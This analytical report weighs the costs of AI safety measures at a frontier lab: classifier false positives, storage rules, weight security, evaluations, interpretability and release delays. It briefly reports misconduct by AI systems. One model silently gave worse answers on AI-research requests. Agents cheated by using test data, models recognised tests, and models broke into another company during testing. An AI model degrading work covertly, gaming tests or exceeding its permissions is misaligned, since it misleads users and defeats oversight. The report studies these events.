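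The classifiers also screened for large-scale attempts to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic argued that this was a safety risk because somebody could release the copy without safeguards. Distillation also lets competitors catch up cheaply, so the restriction also protects Anthropic's revenue, and it would be odd to count it purely as a cost of safety.

According to Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback. The 0.05 percent from the shadow deployment is a share of requests, and a session can contain many requests. If each of 100 requests had an independent 0.05 percent chance of a flag, the session would have about a 4.9 percent chance of at least one. Anthropic did not report Fable 5's rate per request, so the two figures aren't enough to determine how much stricter it was. Specialists were affected far more than the average user, and a molecular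 biologist would get Opus 4.8 for most of the working day.

Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were too broad. Its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the older model. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a larger performance tax to get a smaller time-to-deployment tax. Spending more months narrowing the classifiers would have made every customer wait. Some of the annoyance in June was therefore due to the quick release rather than to safety.

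A fallback also leaves the user better off than a refusal would. Someone whose biology question went to Opus 4.8 got an answer about as good as Anthropic's public models could have given the day before Fable 5's release. The user missed out on Fable 5's improvement, which matters a great deal to a specialist but very little to a student checking a definition.

### The hidden limit on AI research

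Researchers complained, and one limit was especially contentious because users couldn't see it. Fable 5 gave worse answers to requests about building frontier AI without telling users. Anthropic apologised and switched to visible limits, which it said would mean more false positives. One likely reason is that a visible limit shows people where the boundary lies, so the developer has to make it broader to get the same protection.

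For a researcher, a silent drop in quality can be worse than a refusal. A researcher who gets a refusal can go to another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work, or publish an inaccurate measurement of the model's ability. Vague cooperation did better than flat refusal in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but Anthropic's apology suggests that this advantage is small once users find out that answers are being deliberately weakened.

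The episode also makes complaint counts harder to interpret. While the limit was hidden, a researcher who got a bad answer had no reason to blame a safeguard. After the change, each false positive came with a notice. A developer that becomes more honest about its safeguards should expect more complaints about them, even if the safeguards burden users no more than before.

### What later versions changed

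Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks after Fable 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted. Fable 5.1 still hands exploit writing and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's own systems) to an Opus model. Anthropic also describes the change as 60 percent fewer false positives, which is a slightly different claim, because interventions include justified ones.

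Updated safeguards for both versions fire 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model, so the update mostly helped students, patients and curious people. Professional biologists, who had the most to lose, must apply and be vetted to use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards adapted to their work. At first, only a set of US organizations had access.

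We can't calculate a new overall rate from these reductions without knowing how much of the original 5 percent came from each area. But Anthropic was able to make large cuts within three months, which fits its June statement that it had set the safeguards stricter than ideal.

The Fable 5.1 results also come close to directly measuring how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, with Opus 4.8 doing the cybersecurity tasks whenever the safeguards intervened. Assuming that chance variation between runs was small, the safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points, or about 8 percent of the unrestricted score. The loss in ordinary work is probably smaller for most people, but it may be much larger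 for a security engineer.

Even with its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 37.3 percent. A company with a large technical lead can accept this loss in performance and still sell the best product, but a company that is level with its rivals might not be able to.

Customers also lose less from a fallback as the fallback model improves. By the time of Fable 5.1's tests, Opus 5 was answering the biology requests that Opus 4.8 had handled in June.

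### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Nearly everyone who complains about false positives meant no harm. This would be true even if the classifier were very accurate, because attackers are so rare.

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless ones. The last figure is close to what Cunningham and colleagues measured, and the other two are invented. In a million requests, the classifier would catch an average of 9.5 of the 10 dangerous ones and flag about 500 harmless ones. About 98 percent of its flags would be false, even though it correctly lets through 99.95 percent of harmless requests.

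In general, if p is the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of flags that are dangerous = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. The table keeps d at 95 percent and f at 0.05 percent.

| Dangerous requests | Caught per million | Harmless requests flagged per million | Share of flags that are dangerous |
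|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |

If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate about fiftyfold before half of the flagged requests were dangerous. Fable 5's broad coverage made the share of harmless requests among those flagged even larger. Up to 50,000 of every million sessions would have involved a fallback. At that upper limit, if 100 of the million were malicious and the classifiers caught them all, 99.8 percent of the sessions with a fallback would still have been harmless.

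A second check helps because it works on a smaller pool in which dangerous requests are more common. If the probe forwards 55,000 of a million requests, including all ten dangerous ones, the share of dangerous requests rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,500. This makes it much easier for the slower, more accurate classifier to catch them without blocking many harmless requests. Vetting customers also shrinks the pool, by removing professionals who have a good reason to ask.

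None of this settles whether a classifier is worth having. If each false positive in the example wasted $20 of somebody's time, they would cost $10,000 per million requests, or a little over $1,000 for every dangerous request stopped. That looks cheap if even a tiny fraction of those dangerous requests could have led to mass deaths, and expensive if the attackers would have failed anyway or found the same help elsewhere. The number of angry users can help estimate the cost of false positives, but not the benefit of stopping dangerous requests.

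### The 30-day storage rule

If nearly every flag is false, one suspicious request proves little about the person who sent it. A long series of related requests is much better evidence, but the developer can only see the series if it keeps the requests. Anthropic's 30-day rule let it do so. The company also expected the stored data to help it reduce false positives, so the rule could have made the classifiers less annoying.

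Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log all human access and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. But business customers often cared whether the data was kept at all. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the retention rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and offered no way to opt out. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* explains that Anthropic could keep content it flagged for up to two years, and that approved reviewers could read it. Law firms, hospitals and banks owe their own clients confidentiality, and a supplier's promise about how it will use data doesn't necessarily satisfy that duty.

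The same article states that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, though it gives no count. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles that it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed the puzzles. In a risk report in August, Anthropic itself predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, and that its business could suffer unless rivals adopted the same one, which would be a competitive cost. Rivals did not follow, and OpenAI publicly reaffirmed that approved business customers could use its most capable models with nothing stored.

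A business that turned down Fable 5 could keep using earlier Claude models under its existing agreement. Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, so a customer that sent the same amount of work to Opus would have brought in half the revenue. The rule could therefore reduce sales even where it lost no customers, and a count of departures would not show this.

### The third quarter of 2026

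Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a disclosure that US law requires before a company sells stock to the public, discusses Fable's data retention issues, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Companies tell investors about many problems that may never amount to much, so raising the issue shows that Anthropic took the rule's commercial effect seriously but reveals little about the size of that effect.

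Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. This was 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, which was weak growth for Anthropic. Mowshowitz suggests several explanations, namely Fable's data retention issues, people's dislike of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and how impressive OpenAI's Astra model was. Some people also say that customers use less AI in the third quarter because it includes the summer holidays. Refusals and fallbacks are not among the explanations.

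Mowshowitz's list is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and its items overlap. A bank that couldn't accept the storage rule had to stay on the Opus models, which people disliked, so the rule would have hurt more than if those models had been popular. Fable's fallbacks also went to Opus 4.8, so dislike of that model may include some irritation with the safeguards. Willing reported that OpenAI was still preparing to launch Astra when Anthropic changed the storage rule, so Astra can have affected only the last part of the quarter.

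The timing doesn't isolate the rule's effect either. The rule applied in full during July and August, and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July after a government-ordered suspension, according to JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026). The quarter therefore covers the rule's effect fairly well, but everything else on Mowshowitz's list happened in the same months. If the rule cost Anthropic 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter, the loss would be about $340 million, but growth without the rule would have been about 48 percent instead of 45. Quarterly totals can't show an effect of that size when so much else was changing.

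An amended filing in November gave the final revenue figure as $17.0 billion and showed an operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported both. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter loss of $567 million, which followed a second-quarter profit of $974 million, to $5 billion of spending on short-term computing. Anyone who uses the loss as evidence that safety is expensive would first have to account for that spending.

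### Moving the data to the customer

At the start of September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to replace the rule. The data must still be stored for 30 days, but customers can now keep it in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the stored data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. If they find something, the alert goes to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

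Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that customers generally saw the point of the monitoring, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model that required data retention. Adding another supplier that holds sensitive data meant notifying their own clients and rewriting contracts. Anthropic worked out the new design with more than 100 customers and held discussions with every US bank that regulators class as globally important. A company preparing to sell shares wouldn't give that much attention to a few complaints, so the effort is some evidence that the rule was costing it business. But the announcement was also marketing, full of praise from the customers involved, and it contains no figure for lost sales.

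Some of the cost has moved to customers. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud providers for storage, and their own staff now review the alerts. They can expect most alerts to be false because real misuse is rare.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with nothing stored. By its own reasoning about attacks spread over many requests, this left a temporary gap in its defences. Anthropic accepted the gap to satisfy customers, soon after a competitor had offered them better terms. The gap was limited because the classifiers that check each request still ran, only approved organizations qualified, and Anthropic kept the right to withdraw the arrangement. Even so, commercial pressure loosened a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, and the customers who applied that pressure were not complaining about refusals.

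*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new system became available for public testing in November. When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a case file without the prompts or answers, which the customer's security team can load into its existing threat-tracking software. The monitoring also looks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database, so it covers some loss-of-control risks as well as misuse.

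In late November, Anthropic continued to store data by default, including for the newly released Fable 5.2. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers could still opt out of all storage for a limited time, but only for their own internal business use.

The design still raises some doubts. Scanning software has to decrypt data first, wherever the data is stored, and as of September neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which was developing a similar system, had published an independent audit. Alerting the customer works best when the threat is a thief, a dishonest employee or a runaway agent. If the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the wrong people, and Anthropic has to rely on its request-by-request classifiers and on having chosen its customers carefully.

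## Security, evaluations and interpretability: costs that users do not see

Fable 5's classifiers and storage rule changed what customers got, and customers objected to both. Security, evaluations and interpretability mostly don't change the product. They affect a company's own researchers, who may have to wait for permission to run an experiment, and outside testers, who often want more time with a model than they get. Developers publish far less about these burdens than about refusal rates, and there seems to be no published figure for some of them.

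### Security

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to develop it. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that the thief can also remove the safety training.

The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It sets out five security levels, and each corresponds to the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

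- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets;
- SL3: organised cybercrime gangs and dishonest employees;
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies;
- SL5: the operations that those agencies care about most.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 distinct lines of attack. A developer has to defend against all of them, because a thief needs only one to succeed.

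In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading labs were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The companies did not state their levels publicly.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from several AI companies. Its draft rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), give the most detailed picture of what the top security level would involve. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. All work on a protected model would happen on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights would stay in small "enclaves", each in a single building. Staff would work in shielded rooms without windows or wireless devices, and nobody could be in them alone.

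The draft also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, in case every other defence fails. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, copying them out would take 23 days, even if the thief had the whole connection.

The limit also hinders honest researchers. The open model in the earlier probe calculation has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. At two bytes per activation, recording them all produces about 377 kilobytes per token. A record of a million tokens, which is a modest experiment, would take more than four days to send out at the assumed speed. Interpretability researchers would therefore have to do their analysis inside the enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. Even a slightly different analysis would need new code that had passed testing and received a cryptographic signature. The draft's rules are looser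 outside the enclaves, where AI agents can run experiments on confined machines without a full human review of the code.

A 2025 LessWrong forum post, *implications of the ai security gap*, describes how strict security would affect ordinary work. Its author belongs to Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for developers. Researchers would wait for approvals, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. The post argues that safety research might suffer more than capability research, because much of the most promising safety work consists of experiments on the newest model, and good security means giving fewer people access to it. So one kind of catastrophic-risk work can hinder another. The author still considers the slowdown a minimal sacrifice for a company whose product could cause extreme harm.

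For security, the government usually lets each person see only a small part of a project, and Thiergart expects this method to have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. US security clearances also take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Neither the post nor the talk gives a percentage for the slowdown.

There also seems to be no public dollar estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost. Any estimate would be shaky, because the experts RAND surveyed disagreed about what the top levels need. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones.

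The time required is a little clearer. Secure buildings and new kinds of chip take years to plan, so the task force wants companies to start now. It aims for them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. A company that follows this advice will pay for much of the protection before it knows whether it needs it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, which would presumably move some of the expense to the government.

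Users might notice security measures at the top level, SL5. The draft's isolated network is for developing models and using them inside the company. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve customers at SL5 at all. If it couldn't, customers would be unable to buy its best model.

Everyday security can be much less intrusive. Anthropic's staff increasingly work through AI agents, which could misbehave, so the company checks the agents' actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces its measures of this oversight, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. In August 2026, the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts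 a week for a closer look, but only about 50 of these go to a person. Most of the cost is therefore presumably computing rather than staff time.

### What security protects

Unlike refusals, security can help a developer keep its lead over rivals, which it would lose at once if one of them obtained its model's weights.

A simple calculation compares the benefit with the slowdown. Let L be the developer's lead in months, Δp the amount by which better security lowers the chance of a theft over the next H months, and s the fraction by which it slows research. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, security protects the lead as long as

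Δp × L > s × H

Suppose a company is six months ahead, theft would erase that lead, and better security would cut the chance of theft over the coming year from 40 to 10 percent. The security would then save an expected 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of lead. If it slowed research by 15 percent, the company would lose 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 months, so any smaller slowdown would leave it better off than before. With a three-month lead, the break-even slowdown falls to 7.5 percent. A company in a close race has less to lose from theft, and so has a weaker commercial reason to accept strict security rules.

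The calculation leaves out thefts that don't involve weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, some of which a person could give away in a short conversation. It identifies 44 lines of attack and warns that losing this knowledge could erode a technological lead. Keeping it secret means limiting which colleagues can talk to each other, and Thiergart thinks extreme limits would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

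It also assumes that the thief is a competitor. A state that stole a model might use it for cyberattacks without ever selling a chatbot, and the developer might then keep its customers while everyone else faced more danger. RAND reviewed security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and found that the bodies that set them had acted because they thought market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. AI companies have a commercial reason to buy some security, but probably not as much as the public would want.

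### Evaluations

A test for dangerous abilities begins with a guess about how a disaster could happen, such as a model helping a small group make a virus. Staff turn the guess into tasks they can score. They then give the model tools and many attempts, because a test that underestimates the model could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, outside experts help the company identify threats, and internal and external testers try to defeat its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organization METR have also tested its models. External testers use the models through Anthropic's API and don't need access to the weights.

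Developers describe these procedures in far more detail than their costs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws on the open market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. If the test needed 20 of them (an assumed number), they would cost $1 million to $2 million. That is a lot for a small testing company but very little for a developer with billions in revenue.

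Safety testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. Evaluations therefore also need secure, isolated computing, which makes them more expensive.

For the developer, time probably matters more than money. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release when they used to get weeks. Several testing groups often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't simply make up for lost time by running more tests at once. But longer testing does not always mean a later release. Let E be the number of days of testing that need the finished model, and let L be the number of days that the company needs for other launch preparations, such as setting up servers. If both start when the model is finished, testing delays the release by

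max(0, E − L)

If testing takes 10 days and runs alongside 14 days of other preparations, it causes no delay. If it takes 21 days, it causes a delay of a week. These numbers are assumed, and there is no standard public figure for the length of testing or of the other preparations.

A developer can shorten E by doing some of the work earlier. Staff can write the tasks months in advance, run them on unfinished versions of the model during training, and test a new classifier on an older model. But they can't check the finished model together with its final safeguards until the end, because neither exists before then. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing to happen during training because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. Testing at that stage would also make a launch delay less likely, but a company that paused training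 to wait for the results would delay its research instead.

Automation can also speed up the testing of safeguards. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that could find as many ways round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bounties run between April and September. Such a system can test a new safeguard overnight, while a bug bounty may take weeks to attract enough people.

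Evaluations can also make safeguards less annoying. Better tests of Fable 5's capabilities might have let Anthropic block fewer biology requests. But the tests are becoming harder to trust. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested.

Outside testers are getting less time, which suggests that developers find delay expensive. This has nothing to do with users' dislike of refusals. Chan attributes the shrinking time to the fact that outside testing is voluntary. Testers depend on developers for access and have to stay on good terms with them, so it is hard to insist on more time.

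### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers record a model's activations while it runs, look for patterns that match a concept or a behaviour, and then alter a pattern to see whether the model acts differently. This work requires skilled people, plenty of storage and access to the weights. Customers don't notice it, and it delays a release only if the company decides to wait for the results.

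Engineers can use interpretability research to debug a model. If a model gives flattering answers, for example, it helps to know whether it has misjudged the facts or is putting agreement ahead of them, because the two faults need different training. The same methods might also show when a model has recognised a test, which would deal with part of the problem Chan describes.

Cheaper safeguards are the benefit of interpretability best supported by figures, since a probe that reads activations did most of the screening in Anthropic's later classifiers. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on computing to answer customers' requests. Going by the measurements in Anthropic's papers, the older classifiers would have added about $237 million and the newer ones less than $10 million. The saving depends on finding a signal of the danger that is easy to read, which will not always be possible.

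There seems to be no public figure for any developer's spending on interpretability. Some of that spending is also hard to classify as a safety cost, because a tool that finds faults can improve a product as easily as make it safer.

### Safety's share of computing, staff and revenue

The best public figure for safety research as a whole comes from Anthropic, which used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development on safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. If we count only the research and development that AI itself carries out, the share was about 12 percent. The second figure is probably higher because it leaves out the largest training runs, which are mostly meant to improve capabilities.

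Anthropic considers these figures conservative, IT之家 reports. They exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing used for safeguard classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model, so 6 percent of the computing could correspond to a larger share of the staff. Nobody outside the company can check this, since no leading developer seems to publish the share of its staff or total spending that goes to safety.

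The definition can change the figure considerably. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule that would let governments or companies limit the computing used to make AI more capable. They would rather count a harmless activity as capability work than miss capability work. That makes sense for their purpose, but a safety share calculated under their rule would be a minimum estimate.

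Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard report that would list safeguard classifiers separately. In their hypothetical example, classifiers take 4 percent of a company's computing power, and research without capability benefits takes another 4 percent. A reader who saw only the research figure would miss half of the combined 8 percent.

Comparing the 6 percent with revenue requires some assumptions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. Its spending on computing for research and development is unknown, so the table uses three assumed values. The comparison also depends on the measured week being typical of the quarter.

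| Assumed research computing in the quarter | Safety research at 6% | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $240 million | 1.4% |
| $8 billion | $480 million | 2.8% |
| $12 billion | $720 million | 4.2% |

The low figure is about the size of a single contract. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Smalera (2026) mentions a reported deal for computing from xAI at $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, though some of this capacity may serve customers. In May, Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $47 billion (cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026), so the deal would have taken nearly a third of its monthly revenue at the time.

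Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million means that its total costs were about $17.6 billion. Its research computing cannot have cost more than that, so 6 percent of that computing cost at most $1.05 billion, or 6.2 percent of revenue.

Safety staff would add about $190 million a quarter, assuming 500 people at $1.5 million each per year. Added to the table's middle row, that makes about $670 million, or 4 percent of revenue. This total excludes security, classifiers and sales lost to delayed releases, so the full safety cost must be higher.

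A cost that stays at 4 percent of revenue need not leave a careful developer further and further behind. If Anthropic's research computing triples every year (an assumed rate), diverting 6 percent of it from capability research leaves that research with the computing it would otherwise have had about three weeks earlier. The gap stays at three weeks as long as the share stays at 6 percent. This calculation is simplified, because progress doesn't depend on computing alone.

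Giving safety research a much larger share of computing would force a harder choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra computing for safety research must therefore come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers gives them less service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays better services for customers. If those later services are valuable enough, taking the computing from customers is the smaller loss.

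In Gan's simulation, the extra computing for safety is taken from customers and used mostly early on. This lowers a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. These results depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured well. But the simulation shows another way that unseen safety work could affect users, who might get slower answers or lower usage limits and have no reason to blame safety.

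### Whether AI agents will make safety work cheaper

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this safety work. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten faults in a small open model, with each team working on one fault at a time. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get round safety training. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After another AI system checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours.

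On each test, the score is the part of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 scores 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that leaves even one test unimproved gets zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also reject any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.

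For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of about 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Monitoring also caught cheating, such as secretly using test data, in 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

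An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $960 does not include the chips for training or the time people spent building the tests.

In another trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults. The trial resembles real product work much more than experiments on tiny models do, but it covers only a small part of what makes a model safe to release.

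The approach depends on having a reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research without one, where results could look convincing but contain mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. A developer might then release a dangerous model, believing that it had solved the problem. Checking such work properly would take expert time and could use up much of the time the agents save.

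If agents make safety and capability research cheaper at the same rate, a company that keeps the same balance between the two will still spend the same share on safety, so its competitive cost may not shrink. The share falls only if safety work gets cheaper faster than capability research. Security is unlikely to do so, because agents can't do much to speed up the construction of a shielded building.

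## Delayed and limited releases

Customers mostly don't notice security work, testing and interpretability unless this work delays a model's release. A delay costs the developer money, and that cost is easier to estimate than the cost of a refusal because it depends on a few quantities that the company knows and outsiders can roughly guess.

### What a delay costs

While a finished model waits, the developer earns only what its older models bring in. Some customers settle with a rival in the meantime. The developer also gets no feedback from ordinary use, which would help it to fix the model and train the next one. A simple formula adds these losses together:

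cost of delay = m × W + c × M × T + F

- m is the extra margin per week that the new model would earn;
- W is the length of the delay in weeks;
- c is the share of customers who leave because of the delay;
- M is the weekly margin from all customers once the new model is on sale;
- T is the number of weeks that the lost customers stay away;
- F is the value of the lost feedback.

Margin here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers, which is mostly computing. Counting all the lost revenue would overstate the loss, because a company doesn't pay for computing to serve a model that nobody can use.

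Suppose the new model would earn an extra $100 million a week and the developer delays its release by eight weeks. The developer loses 8 × $100 million = $800 million. Suppose also that 2 percent of customers leave over the delay and stay away for a year, and that the developer would otherwise have earned $500 million a week from all its customers, $400 million from older models and $100 million from the new one. Losing those customers costs 0.02 × $500 million × 52 = $520 million, for a total of $1.32 billion before counting feedback.

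These numbers are illustrative, but the $400 million is realistic for a large developer. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44 percent. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that is a gross profit of about $390 million a week.

The value of the lost feedback, F, is the hardest part to estimate. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that real-world use is a leading lab's most powerful means of improving its models. It sees this as a major reason why labs subsidise subscriptions so heavily, with a $200 Claude plan buying an estimated $8,000 of use. If eight weeks of public use would have let the developer finish its next model one week sooner, and that model would also add $100 million a week, then F is $100 million. Some of the missing feedback concerns safety. Anthropic made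 its large cuts in false positives after it released Fable 5, when it could see what ordinary people asked.

A loss of $1.32 billion would have wiped out Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. But Nolan reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The loss would have used less than 1 percent of that. The same delay would matter far more to a start-up with six months of money left.

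The formula can easily overstate the cost when chips are scarce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers in May that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and seen eightyfold growth in the first quarter, which strained its computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*. Such a company would have to take chips from its older models to serve a new one. Fable 5 was twice the price of the Opus models. If we assume it also needed twice as much computing per token, each chip would earn about the same with either model, and m would be close to zero.

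The assumption that lost customers stay away for a year is also a guess. Subscriber turnover is high, so many of the people who left over a delay would have left soon anyway, and some will come back. A bank that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model could stay away for much longer.

### When a rival releases during the delay

Now suppose that a rival releases a comparable model after four weeks. The delayed model would have faced competition from then on even if released on time, so its extra margin would have fallen, say to $60 million a week. The developer therefore loses less in the last four weeks of the delay. But customers who had only complained can now switch to the rival. If the share who leave because of the delay rises from 2 to 5 percent, the total loss increases by about 40 percent.

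| What rivals do | Margin lost during the eight weeks | Customers who leave because of the delay | Margin lost with them over a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing comparable | $800 million | 2% | $520 million | $1.32 billion |
| Release after four weeks | $640 million | 5% | $1.20 billion | $1.84 billion |
| Wait equally long | $800 million | 0% | $0 | $0.80 billion |

In the last row I assume nothing about why the rivals wait.

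Competitors may also release nothing new during those eight weeks, because they are obeying a common rule or have nothing ready. The developer then loses the extra margin for that period, but its customers have no reason to leave.

The chance of the middle case depends on the developer's lead. If a rival's release is equally likely in any of the next 26 weeks, the chance that it falls within an eight-week delay is 8/26, or 31 percent, and the expected cost is about $1.48 billion. If every rival is at least six months behind, the chance is zero. Companies can misjudge their lead. In early June, Anthropic warned that competitors might release similar models in 6 to 12 months, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Three months later, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra, which had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for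 cybersecurity.

OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A security firm that resented Anthropic's restrictions would therefore have gained less by switching to OpenAI than the launch date alone would suggest.

### Late release and late development

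A late release need not slow research, because the developer's own staff can use the model while customers wait. Anthropic was deciding about internal use of its Mythos model in February 2026, and the public did not hear of the model until April. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and "increasingly perform" its research (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. If so, the technical lead depends far more on which models the staff can use than on which are for sale.

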